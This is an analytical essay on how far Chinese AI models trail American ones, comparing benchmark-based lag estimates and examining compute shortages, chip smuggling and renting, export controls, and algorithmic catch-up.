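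That series stops in December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3 of April 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed it in January 2026. Epoch AI has since published scores as of 1 September 2026, which can be used to extend the series. On 15 July 2026 the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025, so the lag was nearly eight months. A day later Kimi K3 matched GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI had released on 5 February, and the lag fell to 5.3 months. No better Chinese model appeared that summer, so by 1 September the lag had risen again to 6.8 months, close to the long-run average.

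A lag counted like this grows by one day every day and drops suddenly when a better Chinese model comes out. A forecast of a lag under six months would have been wrong on 15 July, right on 16 July and wrong again from early August. The lag also depends on the rule that models within one point of each other count as equal. GPT-5.4 Pro, from March, scored 1.2 points more than Kimi K3. If Kimi K3 had scored a quarter of a point higher, which is about a tenth of the margin of error on its score, the two would have counted as equal and the lag on 16 July would have been 4.4 months.

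### Looking backward and looking forward

All these figures are backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. A forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The two gaps can differ even though both start from the same difference in points, because the first depends on how fast the leader has been improving and the second on how fast the follower will improve.

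Suppose the best American model is seven points ahead of the best Chinese one. At the recent American pace of 14 points a year, the best American model was at today's Chinese level six months ago (7 ÷ 14 × 12). At 21 points a year, the same seven points would be a lag of only four months. A lag that shrinks in months may therefore only mean that American progress has sped up. According to thezvi, Kimi K3 lagged by fewer months than before, but more happens in each month. The lag also differs from the time Chinese developers will need to reach today's American level. If Chinese scores rise by 10 points a year, that will take 8.4 months, and by then American scores, rising by 14 points a year, will be almost ten points higher.

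Epoch AI's own conversions from points to months do not always follow the 14-point line. It counted a gap of about seven points between open-weight and closed models as three months in October 2025, and a gap of eight points as four months in May 2026. On the line, eight points would be almost seven months. The difference is partly because the American record rose very fast for a while, by 5.5 points between early February and late April 2026. The rest probably comes from how Epoch AI matches models, since scores rise in jumps as new models are released and two models seldom have equal scores.

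Using trend lines fitted in July 2026, scaling01 put the backward-looking gap at 6.1 months. For the forward-looking gap, scaling01 asked when a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and scaling01 estimated its ECI at 161. The Chinese trend line reaches 161 in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months.

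A forward-looking gap can only be forecast until the follower catches up, after which anyone can check it. Between September 2024 and June 2026, 13 American models set a new record on the ECI. By 1 September 2026, Chinese models had matched or passed ten of them, after 6.5 months on average. The table gives the shortest and longest of these waits and some of the most recent, calculated from Epoch AI's central estimates.

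| American record-holder | Released | ECI | First Chinese model to reach that score | Wait in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | Qwen3 Thinking, July 2025 | 3.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 7.1 |
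| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | none by 1 September 2026 | more than 5.9 |

The waits seem to get shorter partly because, for models released in 2026, only short waits could have ended by September.

### A 2.7 per cent edge

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* bases its finding that the gap has "effectively closed" on votes on Arena, also called LMArena. In March 2026 the best American model there, Claude Opus 4.6, led the best Chinese one, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, by 39 points (1,503 to 1,464), or 2.7 per cent.

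Arena scores work like chess ratings, in that only the differences between them matter. A lead of 39 points means that people would prefer the American model in about 56 of 100 comparisons. Expressing that lead as a percentage of the score means very little, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, no vote would change, but the American lead would fall to 1.6 per cent.

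The ECI showed a much larger gap in the same month. The best Chinese model on it in mid-March was Kimi K2.5, which was level with OpenAI's o3-pro of June 2025, a lag of nine months. Epoch AI's list has no score for ByteDance's model, so the true lag may have been shorter. A forecast that the gap would close by March 2026 was therefore correct on Arena but far off on the ECI. The two can differ this much because most people ask Arena's models fairly ordinary questions, which a nine-month-old model already answers well. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that developers can adapt their models to Arena, partly by trying out several versions there.

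*Close, But How Close?* (2026), from SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, estimates the gap at 1.4 to 6.8 per cent, depending on the method, though even the higher figure sounds small. The project used three sources of data on 447 models and was last updated on 20 March 2026.

A gap measured in percentages is small when many of the tests are nearly solved, as with the invented benchmark above. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. On problems from a mathematics competition, it scored 96 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 99, which means DeepSeek's model failed about four times as often. On a test of rewriting programs in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78 per cent. An average over many tests like the mathematics one would make the two models look almost equal.

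### Tests that developers choose themselves

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, but on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report it looked about two months behind. The choice of tests accounts for most of the difference. CAISI repeated one of DeepSeek's tests to check its own set-up and got the same result, so there is no sign that DeepSeek fabricated its results. CAISI chose its nine benchmarks before it saw any results, and it kept one of them, the program-rewriting test, entirely private.

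CAISI is a US government agency and may not be a neutral judge of an American lead, but the ECI supports its estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch AI gives the model a score of 149.2, within a point of GPT-5, which CAISI also found to be the most similar model. The eight-month estimate is less reliable for China as a whole, because Kimi K2.6, released the same week, scored 151.0 on the ECI, which puts it about six and a half months behind.

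SPAR compared 194 scores that developers reported for their own models with independent results for the same model and benchmark. The developers' scores were 5 percentage points higher on average, and the difference between American and Chinese developers was well within what chance would produce. The comparison therefore gives no reason to discount scores reported by Chinese companies more than those reported by American ones.

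Developers can also train for particular benchmarks. When the tasks are public, a model may have been trained on them or on thousands of similar ones, and its score then overstates how well it does on other tasks. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds open-weight models 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones but only 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. Training for the public tests would explain the difference, but so might private tests that cover skills in which open-weight models are weaker. Distillation could inflate scores in a similar way in the areas where developers use it most.

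### The dispute over Kimi K3

In Moonshot's published results on 35 benchmarks, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tested work with images or work as an agent, and none tested hacking, biology or long documents. Hardly any tested mathematics. When Epoch AI ran FrontierMath, its very hard mathematics test, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

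Independent results also gave the enthusiasts some support. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranked Kimi K3 third on its Intelligence Index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. scaling01 estimated the lag at 1.2 to 1.6 months on that index, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. Because agent tasks and short programming jobs make up 58 per cent of the Intelligence Index, scaling01 treats it as a measure of everyday usefulness, which may well make it the better measure for a company choosing a model.

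Long-term forecasts differ even more. If scaling01's trend lines continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Intelligence Index in late 2027 but never on the ECI. A forecast that China will lead by 2028 could therefore be right or wrong depending on the index, which the forecaster may not have specified.

Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. State of AI had specified that a win in a single area would not count towards its leaderboard prediction. A Chinese model had to come first in a broad ranking and stay there after routine updates. Without that rule, many people would have considered the prediction fulfilled in July.

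The claim of zero months is weakest in cybersecurity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests that the British and American government institutes ran together. In one, models tried to turn known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 never gained full control in 41 attempts, while the best American models did so in 20 of 41 on average. In the other, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, and the best American models got to between 28 and 29. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests, so the results show what the models can do rather than what ordinary customers can get them to do.

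Kimi K3 had caught up in designing web pages and, according to scaling01, in writing efficient code for AI chips. It was one to six months behind on broad measures and clearly behind the best models in hacking.

### Open-weight models and the figures for late 2026

The most recent overall figure, from December 2026, is in Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which used Artificial Analysis' scores to put the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts the lag at 93 days and the gap to the top closed models at 11 to 12 points on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives the model 55 points, compared with a median of 27 for comparable models. The model also used 150 million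 tokens to complete the tests, compared with a median of 87 million, and a lag in months doesn't reflect this extra computation.

Dborin's *Prediction* looked at how long open-weight models had taken to catch up on the same index and predicted that one would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. By Raschka's count, the gap on that day was still three months, so the forecast was wrong.

Raschka's figure is for open-weight models, and not every leading Chinese model is one. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025) notes that Alibaba did not release the weights of its largest model, Qwen3-Max. In Stanford HAI's figures for March 2026, the best open-weight model was 49 points behind the leading American model, and the best Chinese model was 39 points behind. As long as the best open-weight model is Chinese, its lag is an upper limit on the lag of the best Chinese model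 of any kind, measured on the same index.

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimates that open-weight models lag by 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The estimate uses data up to 1 September 2026 on the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy, but its result is close to Epoch AI's four months.

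Cybersecurity figures vary more. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag there at six to seven months, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. An earlier study by the UK's AI Security Institute, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking, where it matched an American model released four months earlier, than in general ability, where it matched one released six months earlier. Kimi K3's poor results therefore don't establish that Chinese models always trail furthest in cybersecurity.

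### Models that American developers have not released

All these figures compare models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it and fifteen weeks before the release of Fable 5, a model of about the same ability. During those fifteen weeks, the best public American model was probably weaker than the best American model in existence.

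This hardly affects the backward-looking gap. An American model that anyone could use had passed Kimi K3's level by 5 March 2026. If Mythos Preview was already as good in February as it was in April, an American model had passed that level nine days earlier. The difference in points and the forward-looking gap are affected more, because both depend on how good the best American model is today. scaling01 suspected in July that Anthropic and OpenAI had already finished much stronger models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, and were holding them back because the law on releasing such models was unclear. Fable 5.1 had come out by the time Tom's Hardware wrote about Mozilla's figures, which fits the suspicion but does not show when Anthropic finished the model.

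Chinese developers also have unreleased models, so the comparison depends on how long each side waits before releasing a finished model. American developers wait about a month longer, scaling01 guesses, because their safety testing is more thorough. If so, a five-month lag between releases would mean a lag of about six months between finished models.

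## How a shortage of computing power holds Chinese developers back

Most forecasters who expect the United States to stay ahead say the reason is that Chinese developers have far less compute. Justin Lin gave this reason in Beijing, and the AI Futures Project and Anthropic, both American, also give it. Estimates of the shortage improved considerably in 2026. It is less clear how many months of lag the shortage causes, since Chinese models trail by about half a year although China has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute.

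### How chips become better models

Developers use computing power to train models, run experiments and serve users. Doubling both a model's parameters and its training text quadruples the number of operations needed to train it. A developer with a quarter of a competitor's chips has to train a smaller model, use less text or train for four times as long.

Before a large training run, researchers test new designs and training methods on small models, and most of the ideas fail. If each test occupies 1,000 chips for a week, a team with 20,000 chips can run 20 tests a week and a team with 2,000 can run two. The newsletter Gradient Flow attributes a significant share of model improvement to this cycle of testing, which chip shortages slow down. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax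 and Zhipu combined.

Serving users brings in money for more chips, but it also takes chips away from research. A company that runs short will usually delay research first, because users expect an answer within seconds and an experiment can wait a week. Suppose an American company has 100,000 chips, a Chinese one has 20,000, and each needs 15,000 to serve its users. That leaves the American company 85,000 chips for research and the Chinese company 5,000. The American company then has 17 times as many chips for research, though it has only five times as many in total.

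The example exaggerates, because American companies also have more users. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, and ChatGPT has more than twice as many a week. Still, serving users seems to take most of the Chinese chips in active use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which counts workloads instead of chips, implies a split of about three quarters for serving users and a quarter for training models. The newsletter admits that this involved a lot of guessing.

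Its estimate also assumes that only a fifth of China's installed AI chips are working at any moment, which is surprisingly low for a country short of chips. Part of the explanation may be that many of them are scattered over small sites, where they are of little use for a frontier training run, which needs thousands of chips in one cluster. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) criticises the inefficient way China allocates AI chips to companies, and describes a national network meant to pool computing power across public and private data centres.

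### How much compute each country has

Most estimates use a unit called the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines it as the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can do in a second, divided by the same figure for Nvidia's H100. The unit doesn't account for memory, so an H200 counts the same as an H100 even though it serves users faster. It is also based on the rated speed of Huawei's chips, which they may not reach in practice.

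Epoch AI assigns chips to countries by where they end up, which gives the United States a 72 per cent share and China 10 per cent. A chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia therefore does not count towards China's share. Epoch AI's separate ownership figures leave out smuggled chips.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That was about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's, so China had roughly 9 per cent of the world total, close to the 10 per cent figure. The estimate for smuggling ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million with 90 per cent confidence, and this uncertainty alone could put China's share anywhere between about 7 and 13 per cent.

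The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It put China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and expected 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The 2027 forecast assumed that renting would keep growing. The institute also gives the United States a 16-fold advantage in training compute, more than twice Epoch AI's ratio for all AI compute. Both could be right if Chinese companies use a smaller share of their chips for training than American companies do, but the difference may come only from the two organizations' methods.

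Capital spending shows a similar gap. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, cites Goldman Sachs projections for 2026 of about $764 billion for Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle, and about $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, a ratio of 7.5 to one. Chinese spending was growing slightly faster, by more than 80 per cent a year against 76 per cent, but at those rates the ratio would have been only slightly higher a year earlier, at 7.7. These figures include buildings and other equipment as well as chips. A dollar also buys less compute in China. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimated in 2025 that export controls had made compute about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies. If that still holds, the American companies are buying about 12 times as much compute.

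### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Estimates of national computing power depend on trade records and company reports, but researchers can examine a single large site in satellite images. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimated that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia held 81,000 H100-equivalents, drew 170 megawatts for its computers and had cost $6.4 billion. The site has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which would therefore have a little over 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

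Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains how Epoch AI arrived at the figure. Epoch's researchers counted and measured the cooling equipment on the roofs, then used the amount of heat it could remove to estimate how much electricity the computers could use. The equipment on all four buildings could handle 286 megawatts. As a check, the researchers compared this with the capacity of the site's electrical substation, which can supply 304 megawatts, and its backup generators, which can supply 230. From Huawei's chip sales, they estimated that the buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs, each rated at roughly three quarters of an H100, and 8,000 older 910Bs.

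The spread between those figures suggests that the estimate could easily be off by a quarter, and satellite images cannot show whether the racks inside are full. Neither problem would change the comparison much, because even with twice its estimated capacity, Horinger would reach only 14 per cent of Colossus 2. Epoch AI expects a fourth building to start operating in late December 2026, bringing Horinger to 104,000 H100-equivalents, and a fifth to bring it to 141,000 in early 2028.

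The 7 per cent figure compares two sites, so it is a better guide to how large a training run each country can do in one place than to their total compute. China's total compute as a share of America's is about twice as high. Chinese developers have had access to larger clusters than Horinger, but mostly by renting them abroad.

### The "Why America Wins" calculation

In *Why America Wins*, a defence of its scenario, the AI Futures Project explains why China would be only a few months behind even if America has five or more times as much compute. It starts by estimating that the United States had 75 per cent of advanced AI chips in 2024, China 15 per cent and everyone else 10 per cent, and it expects these shares to stay about the same through 2027.

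But the American chips belong to many companies. Google had the most, with about 15 per cent of the world total, and used some of them for work other than AI. OpenAI had 5 to 10 per cent, and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. In the scenario, China starts to merge its developers' compute in 2026, and a single national project soon has 10 per cent of the world total, out of China's 15 per cent. The American companies stay separate, and the largest grows to between 15 and 20 per cent. It then has 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese project, and the group forecasts that the Chinese project will lag by three to six months.

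The post doesn't explain how to convert this ratio into months, but other figures allow a rough estimate. According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress found that a 16-fold American advantage in training compute would put Chinese models about 13 months behind if they did not copy American ones. Sixteen is four doublings, so if all doublings count equally, each adds a little over three months. At that rate, the scenario's ratio gives a lag of two to three months, slightly less than the group's own forecast.

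The table repeats the calculation with Epoch AI's current figure for China and keeps the American leader at 15 to 20 per cent throughout. That range still looks reasonable, because the five largest American owners held an average of 14 per cent each at the end of 2025. The 2 per cent in the third row is an assumed figure for a large Chinese company.

| Assumption | Share of the leading Chinese project | American leader's advantage | Lag from compute alone |
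|---|---|---|---|
| China has 15% and pools two thirds of it | 10% | 1.5–2 times | 2–3 months |
| China has 10% and pools two thirds of it | 6.7% | 2.3–3 times | 4–5 months |
| No pooling, a large company leads | 2% | 7.5–10 times | 9–11 months |
| No pooling, a developer of DeepSeek's size leads | 1% | 15–20 times | 13–14 months |

The assumption about pooling affects the lag most. Lowering China's share from 15 to 10 per cent adds about two months, and assuming no merger adds another six to nine. There is little sign of a merger so far. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still release competing models, and each has to find its own chips.

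By this calculation, Chinese models should now be 9 to 14 months behind, but in the summer of 2026 they were 5 to 8 months behind on the ECI. The AI Futures Project's forecast of 3 to 6 months was therefore close, even though the merger it was based on had not happened. Something other than Chinese compute must explain the difference, most likely distillation.

The group also considers whether China could make up for missing chips with more researchers. It supposes that China has two to four times as much talent as the United States. In its model of AI research, a workforce a thousand times larger speeds up progress only 25 times, because the researchers have to wait for compute, and the group concludes that two to four times would hardly matter. But if every doubling of the workforce helps equally, each one speeds up progress by 38 per cent in this model, so four times as many researchers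 would make progress about 90 per cent faster. The group's better reason for doubting the Chinese advantage is that American companies can hire from the whole world.

### Chips bought, smuggled and rented

Besides using Chinese chips, Chinese developers can get around the shortage by buying American chips that the rules allow, obtaining smuggled ones or renting time on chips abroad.

China's legal chip purchases have varied with US and Chinese policy. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with US export rules. China had imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s before Washington restricted the chip in April 2025, according to Epoch AI. In 2026, Beijing held back imports of the H200, and Chinese companies instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards made for games and design work, 80,000 Hours reports. These cards fall just under the export limits.

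Smuggling is the hardest to measure. Epoch AI estimated it in two ways. It first collected cases from indictments and press investigations, in which nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had allegedly been diverted from legal trade. It then assumed that the authorities and journalists had detected about a quarter of the total, and allowed for false accusations and chips that never arrived. This gave a median of 530,000. Its second estimate, based on the number of sellers in China and how much each sold, was 700,000. The two estimates are fairly close, but they rely on some of the same cases, and the detection rate is a guess based partly on how often tax evasion and corporate fraud are detected.

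Smuggling may have fallen since. Malaysia began requiring permits for AI chip exports after Washington threatened to restrict shipments there, and Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours.

Renting grew quickly because it was legal. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, reported in May that large cloud companies were investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that Chinese customers had reserved much of the computing power for five to seven years. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, by November rented chips made up about a fifth of China's compute and a third of the compute in clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. ChinaTalk puts that third at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly what Anthropic was using at the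 end of 2025, but warns that its numbers are only illustrative. It also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs that four Chinese developers had trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies can only rent or smuggle.

The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres targets this supply of rented compute. In ChinaTalk's model, each 10% of that compute the rule stops delays the growth of China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The rule would have to stop about half of it to cause the six-month delay in the title. That delay is in compute, and the effect on model quality would be smaller. If compute doubles every nine months, as Epoch AI's *AI chips* finds for newly sold capacity worldwide, six months is two thirds of a doubling, which adds only about two months to the lag between models.

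Even that depends on enforcement. The rule exempts computers that only recommend content, such as the next video in an app. The operator of the two largest sites in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company believed to be ByteDance, and officials will have to decide how much of that customer's computing really goes into recommendations.

### China's advantage in electricity

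China has much less trouble finding power for its data centres. It added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, according to City Journal's *Trump's Misguided Chips Deal With China*. In *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, Heffernan writes that China added more than eight times as much capacity as the United States in 2025. Heffernan thinks energy will decide the contest, and cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that American data centres will be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028.

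Cheap electricity helps China use less efficient chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing per unit of electricity as Huawei's, Xataka reports. But Huawei would still have to make enough chips. To match Colossus 2 with the kind of chips at Horinger, it would need about 2.4 gigawatts, less than 1 per cent of the capacity China added in 2024. It would also need about 1.5 million Ascend chips, twice the 750,000 of its newest model that it hoped to make in 2026.

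DeepSeek's plans will show whether China's chip supply is improving. The company intends to fill a site of about one gigawatt in Inner Mongolia with Huawei chips, and the first part could open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. The AI Futures Project expects electricity supply to become a serious problem for the US only after 2028. It writes that China will be in a strong position if the most important advances in AI come in the 2030s.

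### Do export controls preserve the lead?

Supporters of export controls argue that China would catch up faster with American chips than with its own. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The Institute for Progress estimates that, with chips of that generation, Chinese developers could build training clusters as capable as American ones by spending 50 per cent more.

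The most direct evidence that the controls are slowing Chinese developers comes from Chinese companies since the November rule. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the company would train its models more slowly and release updates late, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Lin Feng reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Zhipu's GLM-5.5 has missed its expected November release and may not appear until 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said its major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas compute.

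A company with a late model has good reason to blame Washington, so its explanation calls for some caution. American developers were also blocking distillation at the time. Kyle Chan, whom Lin Feng quotes, expects the blocks on distillation to affect updates of existing models first, and the loss of rented compute to affect the large training runs behind new ones. A delay in November 2026, days after the rule took effect, may therefore owe more to the blocks on distillation than to the rule.

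If each doubling of compute changes the lag by a little over three months, chip policy has a modest effect. Adding three million H200s to China's 4.6 million H100-equivalents would shorten the lag by a little over two months. Ending all renting and smuggling, which the Institute for Progress estimates supply more than two fifths of China's compute, would lengthen it by almost three months. To lengthen the lag from seven months to 12, the lower figure Anthropic gives, controls on compute alone would have to cut China's compute by about two thirds relative to America's. The rule may understate the effect of losing large clusters, though, because a developer that can't do a flagship training run has no new model to release.

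Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, draws the opposite conclusion. He has said that the controls cost Nvidia its Chinese market, and wants to sell China more chips so that its developers keep using American technology. Nvidia would profit from this, but others without chips to sell make a similar argument. In *Two Can Play at That Game*, Jordamøn (2026) argues that Washington has taught Beijing not to rely on American chips, because it restricted them, allowed them and then restricted them again. China started a third national chip fund, worth $47.5 billion, in 2024, and Shanghai and other cities began to require state-owned data centres to buy more than half their chips domestically.

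Sales figures support part of this argument. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expected to sell about $12 billion of AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. It also reports that Huang puts Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to Huawei's chips before releasing it. The bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90 per cent of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025, according to Hindustan Times.

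Domestic chips can make up a rising share of China's compute even as the total falls. Suppose China gets six units of compute from abroad and makes four itself. If foreign supply then falls to half a unit and domestic output rises to four and a half, the domestic share goes from 40 to 90 per cent while the total falls by half. Something like this has already happened on a smaller scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* attributes Huawei's new position as China's main source of AI compute to the pause in Nvidia's official exports.

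More American sales probably would not have stopped the Chinese effort either. China set up its first national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the United States restricted AI chips. The Institute for Progress argues that China will reserve part of its market for Huawei whatever the United States does, and that the controls on chip-making tools keep Huawei from meeting the demand. Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, has confirmed that the company lacks the capacity to satisfy even Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

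Beijing's reluctance to let in the H200 complicates both sides' arguments. If China turns down chips it may legally buy, allowing the sales does little to shrink the American lead, contrary to what supporters of the controls fear. It also does little to keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's technology, which is Huang's hope.

The controls could well preserve the American lead for some years while also speeding up the development of Chinese substitutes that eventually end it. The AI Futures Project, which strongly supports the controls, thinks that with weak enforcement a slight American lead in 2027 would shrink to almost nothing by 2030. With strict enforcement, it expects a strong lead until 2035 or later, provided the controls also cover the equipment and components China needs to make its own chips.

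## How trailing developers catch up

Leading Chinese developers are several months closer to the American frontier than one would expect from their shortage of compute alone, because followers can read the leader's papers, hire its staff and train on its models' outputs. They also need less compute each year to match an old model.

### Old capabilities get cheaper

Each year, better methods and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, a trend researchers call algorithmic progress. Suppose a leader trains a model with 10²⁶ operations and a follower can use only a fifth as many. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, the follower can match the leader's model after t years, where gᵗ = 5. That takes about 18 months if g = 3 and a little over eight months if g = 10.

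The follower's compute also grows. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If the follower's compute grows at that rate while the compute it needs falls by a factor of g each year, the wait of t years satisfies (5g)ᵗ = 5 and is much shorter than if the follower's compute stayed fixed.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed (g) | Wait if the follower's budget stays fixed | Wait if its budget grows fivefold a year |
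|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 41 months | 9 months |
| 3 times | 18 months | 7 months |
| 10 times | 8 months | 5 months |
| 60 times | 5 months | 3 months |

These rates span most of the published estimates. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds a rate of about 1.6 times a year when training data and model size stay the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found 2 to 6 times. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks only at how fast later models match abilities that others have already reached, which is what matters for a follower. It finds 16 to 60 times, depending on how the results are averaged.

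None of these figures is reliable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also finds a median efficiency gain of about tenfold a year, but its individual results range from 2-fold to 400-fold, and its authors call the method quite unreliable. Epoch AI points out that a tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which is six years older and fairly similar in design. It suspects that much of the gain comes from better training data.

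The last column of the table doesn't depend much on the rate. If both sides' budgets keep growing quickly, a fivefold compute gap produces a lag of 3 to 9 months under any of these estimates. A tenfold gap, which is closer to the real one, produces a lag of 10 months at g = 3 and 7 months at g = 10. This is the main reason a very large difference in chips has produced a lag of months rather than years.

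The calculation favors the follower because it assumes that the follower always knows the best current methods and leaves out training time, which Epoch AI puts at perhaps three months. Some methods also work better at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two such changes, one of them the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In its experiments, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If newer methods behave the same way, a developer with fewer chips gains less from each.

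### Published research and open weights

Trailing developers learn a lot just from seeing that something works. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), but said little about how it trained the model. Within months, several other developers had their own reasoning models. Epoch AI gives another example from biology, where a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

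Open-weight models save followers even more work by giving them a finished model to build on. DeepSeek, for example, trained several of Alibaba's open Qwen models on answers from its own reasoning model, R1. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) observes that Chinese developers now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves. If that continues, they will learn less from one another.

American companies can read Chinese papers and download Chinese models too, so Epoch AI doubts that the spread of ideas favours the side with less compute by much. If both sides adopt a method that halves the cost of training, a tenfold gap in compute stays the same.

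### DeepSeek's efficient designs

A shortage of chips gives developers a reason to use less computation, and DeepSeek has published several of its methods for doing so. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, divided into many small networks called experts, but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual rule of thumb. A model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would have needed 18 times as many operations, though it would probably have been somewhat better.

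Another of DeepSeek's methods, multi-head latent attention, saves memory. As a model generates text, it keeps a record of all the text so far in the chip's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and for long texts this record can fill much of that memory. DeepSeek's models store a compressed version. The company reported that the record took 93 per cent less memory in V2 than in its previous model, so each chip could serve more users.

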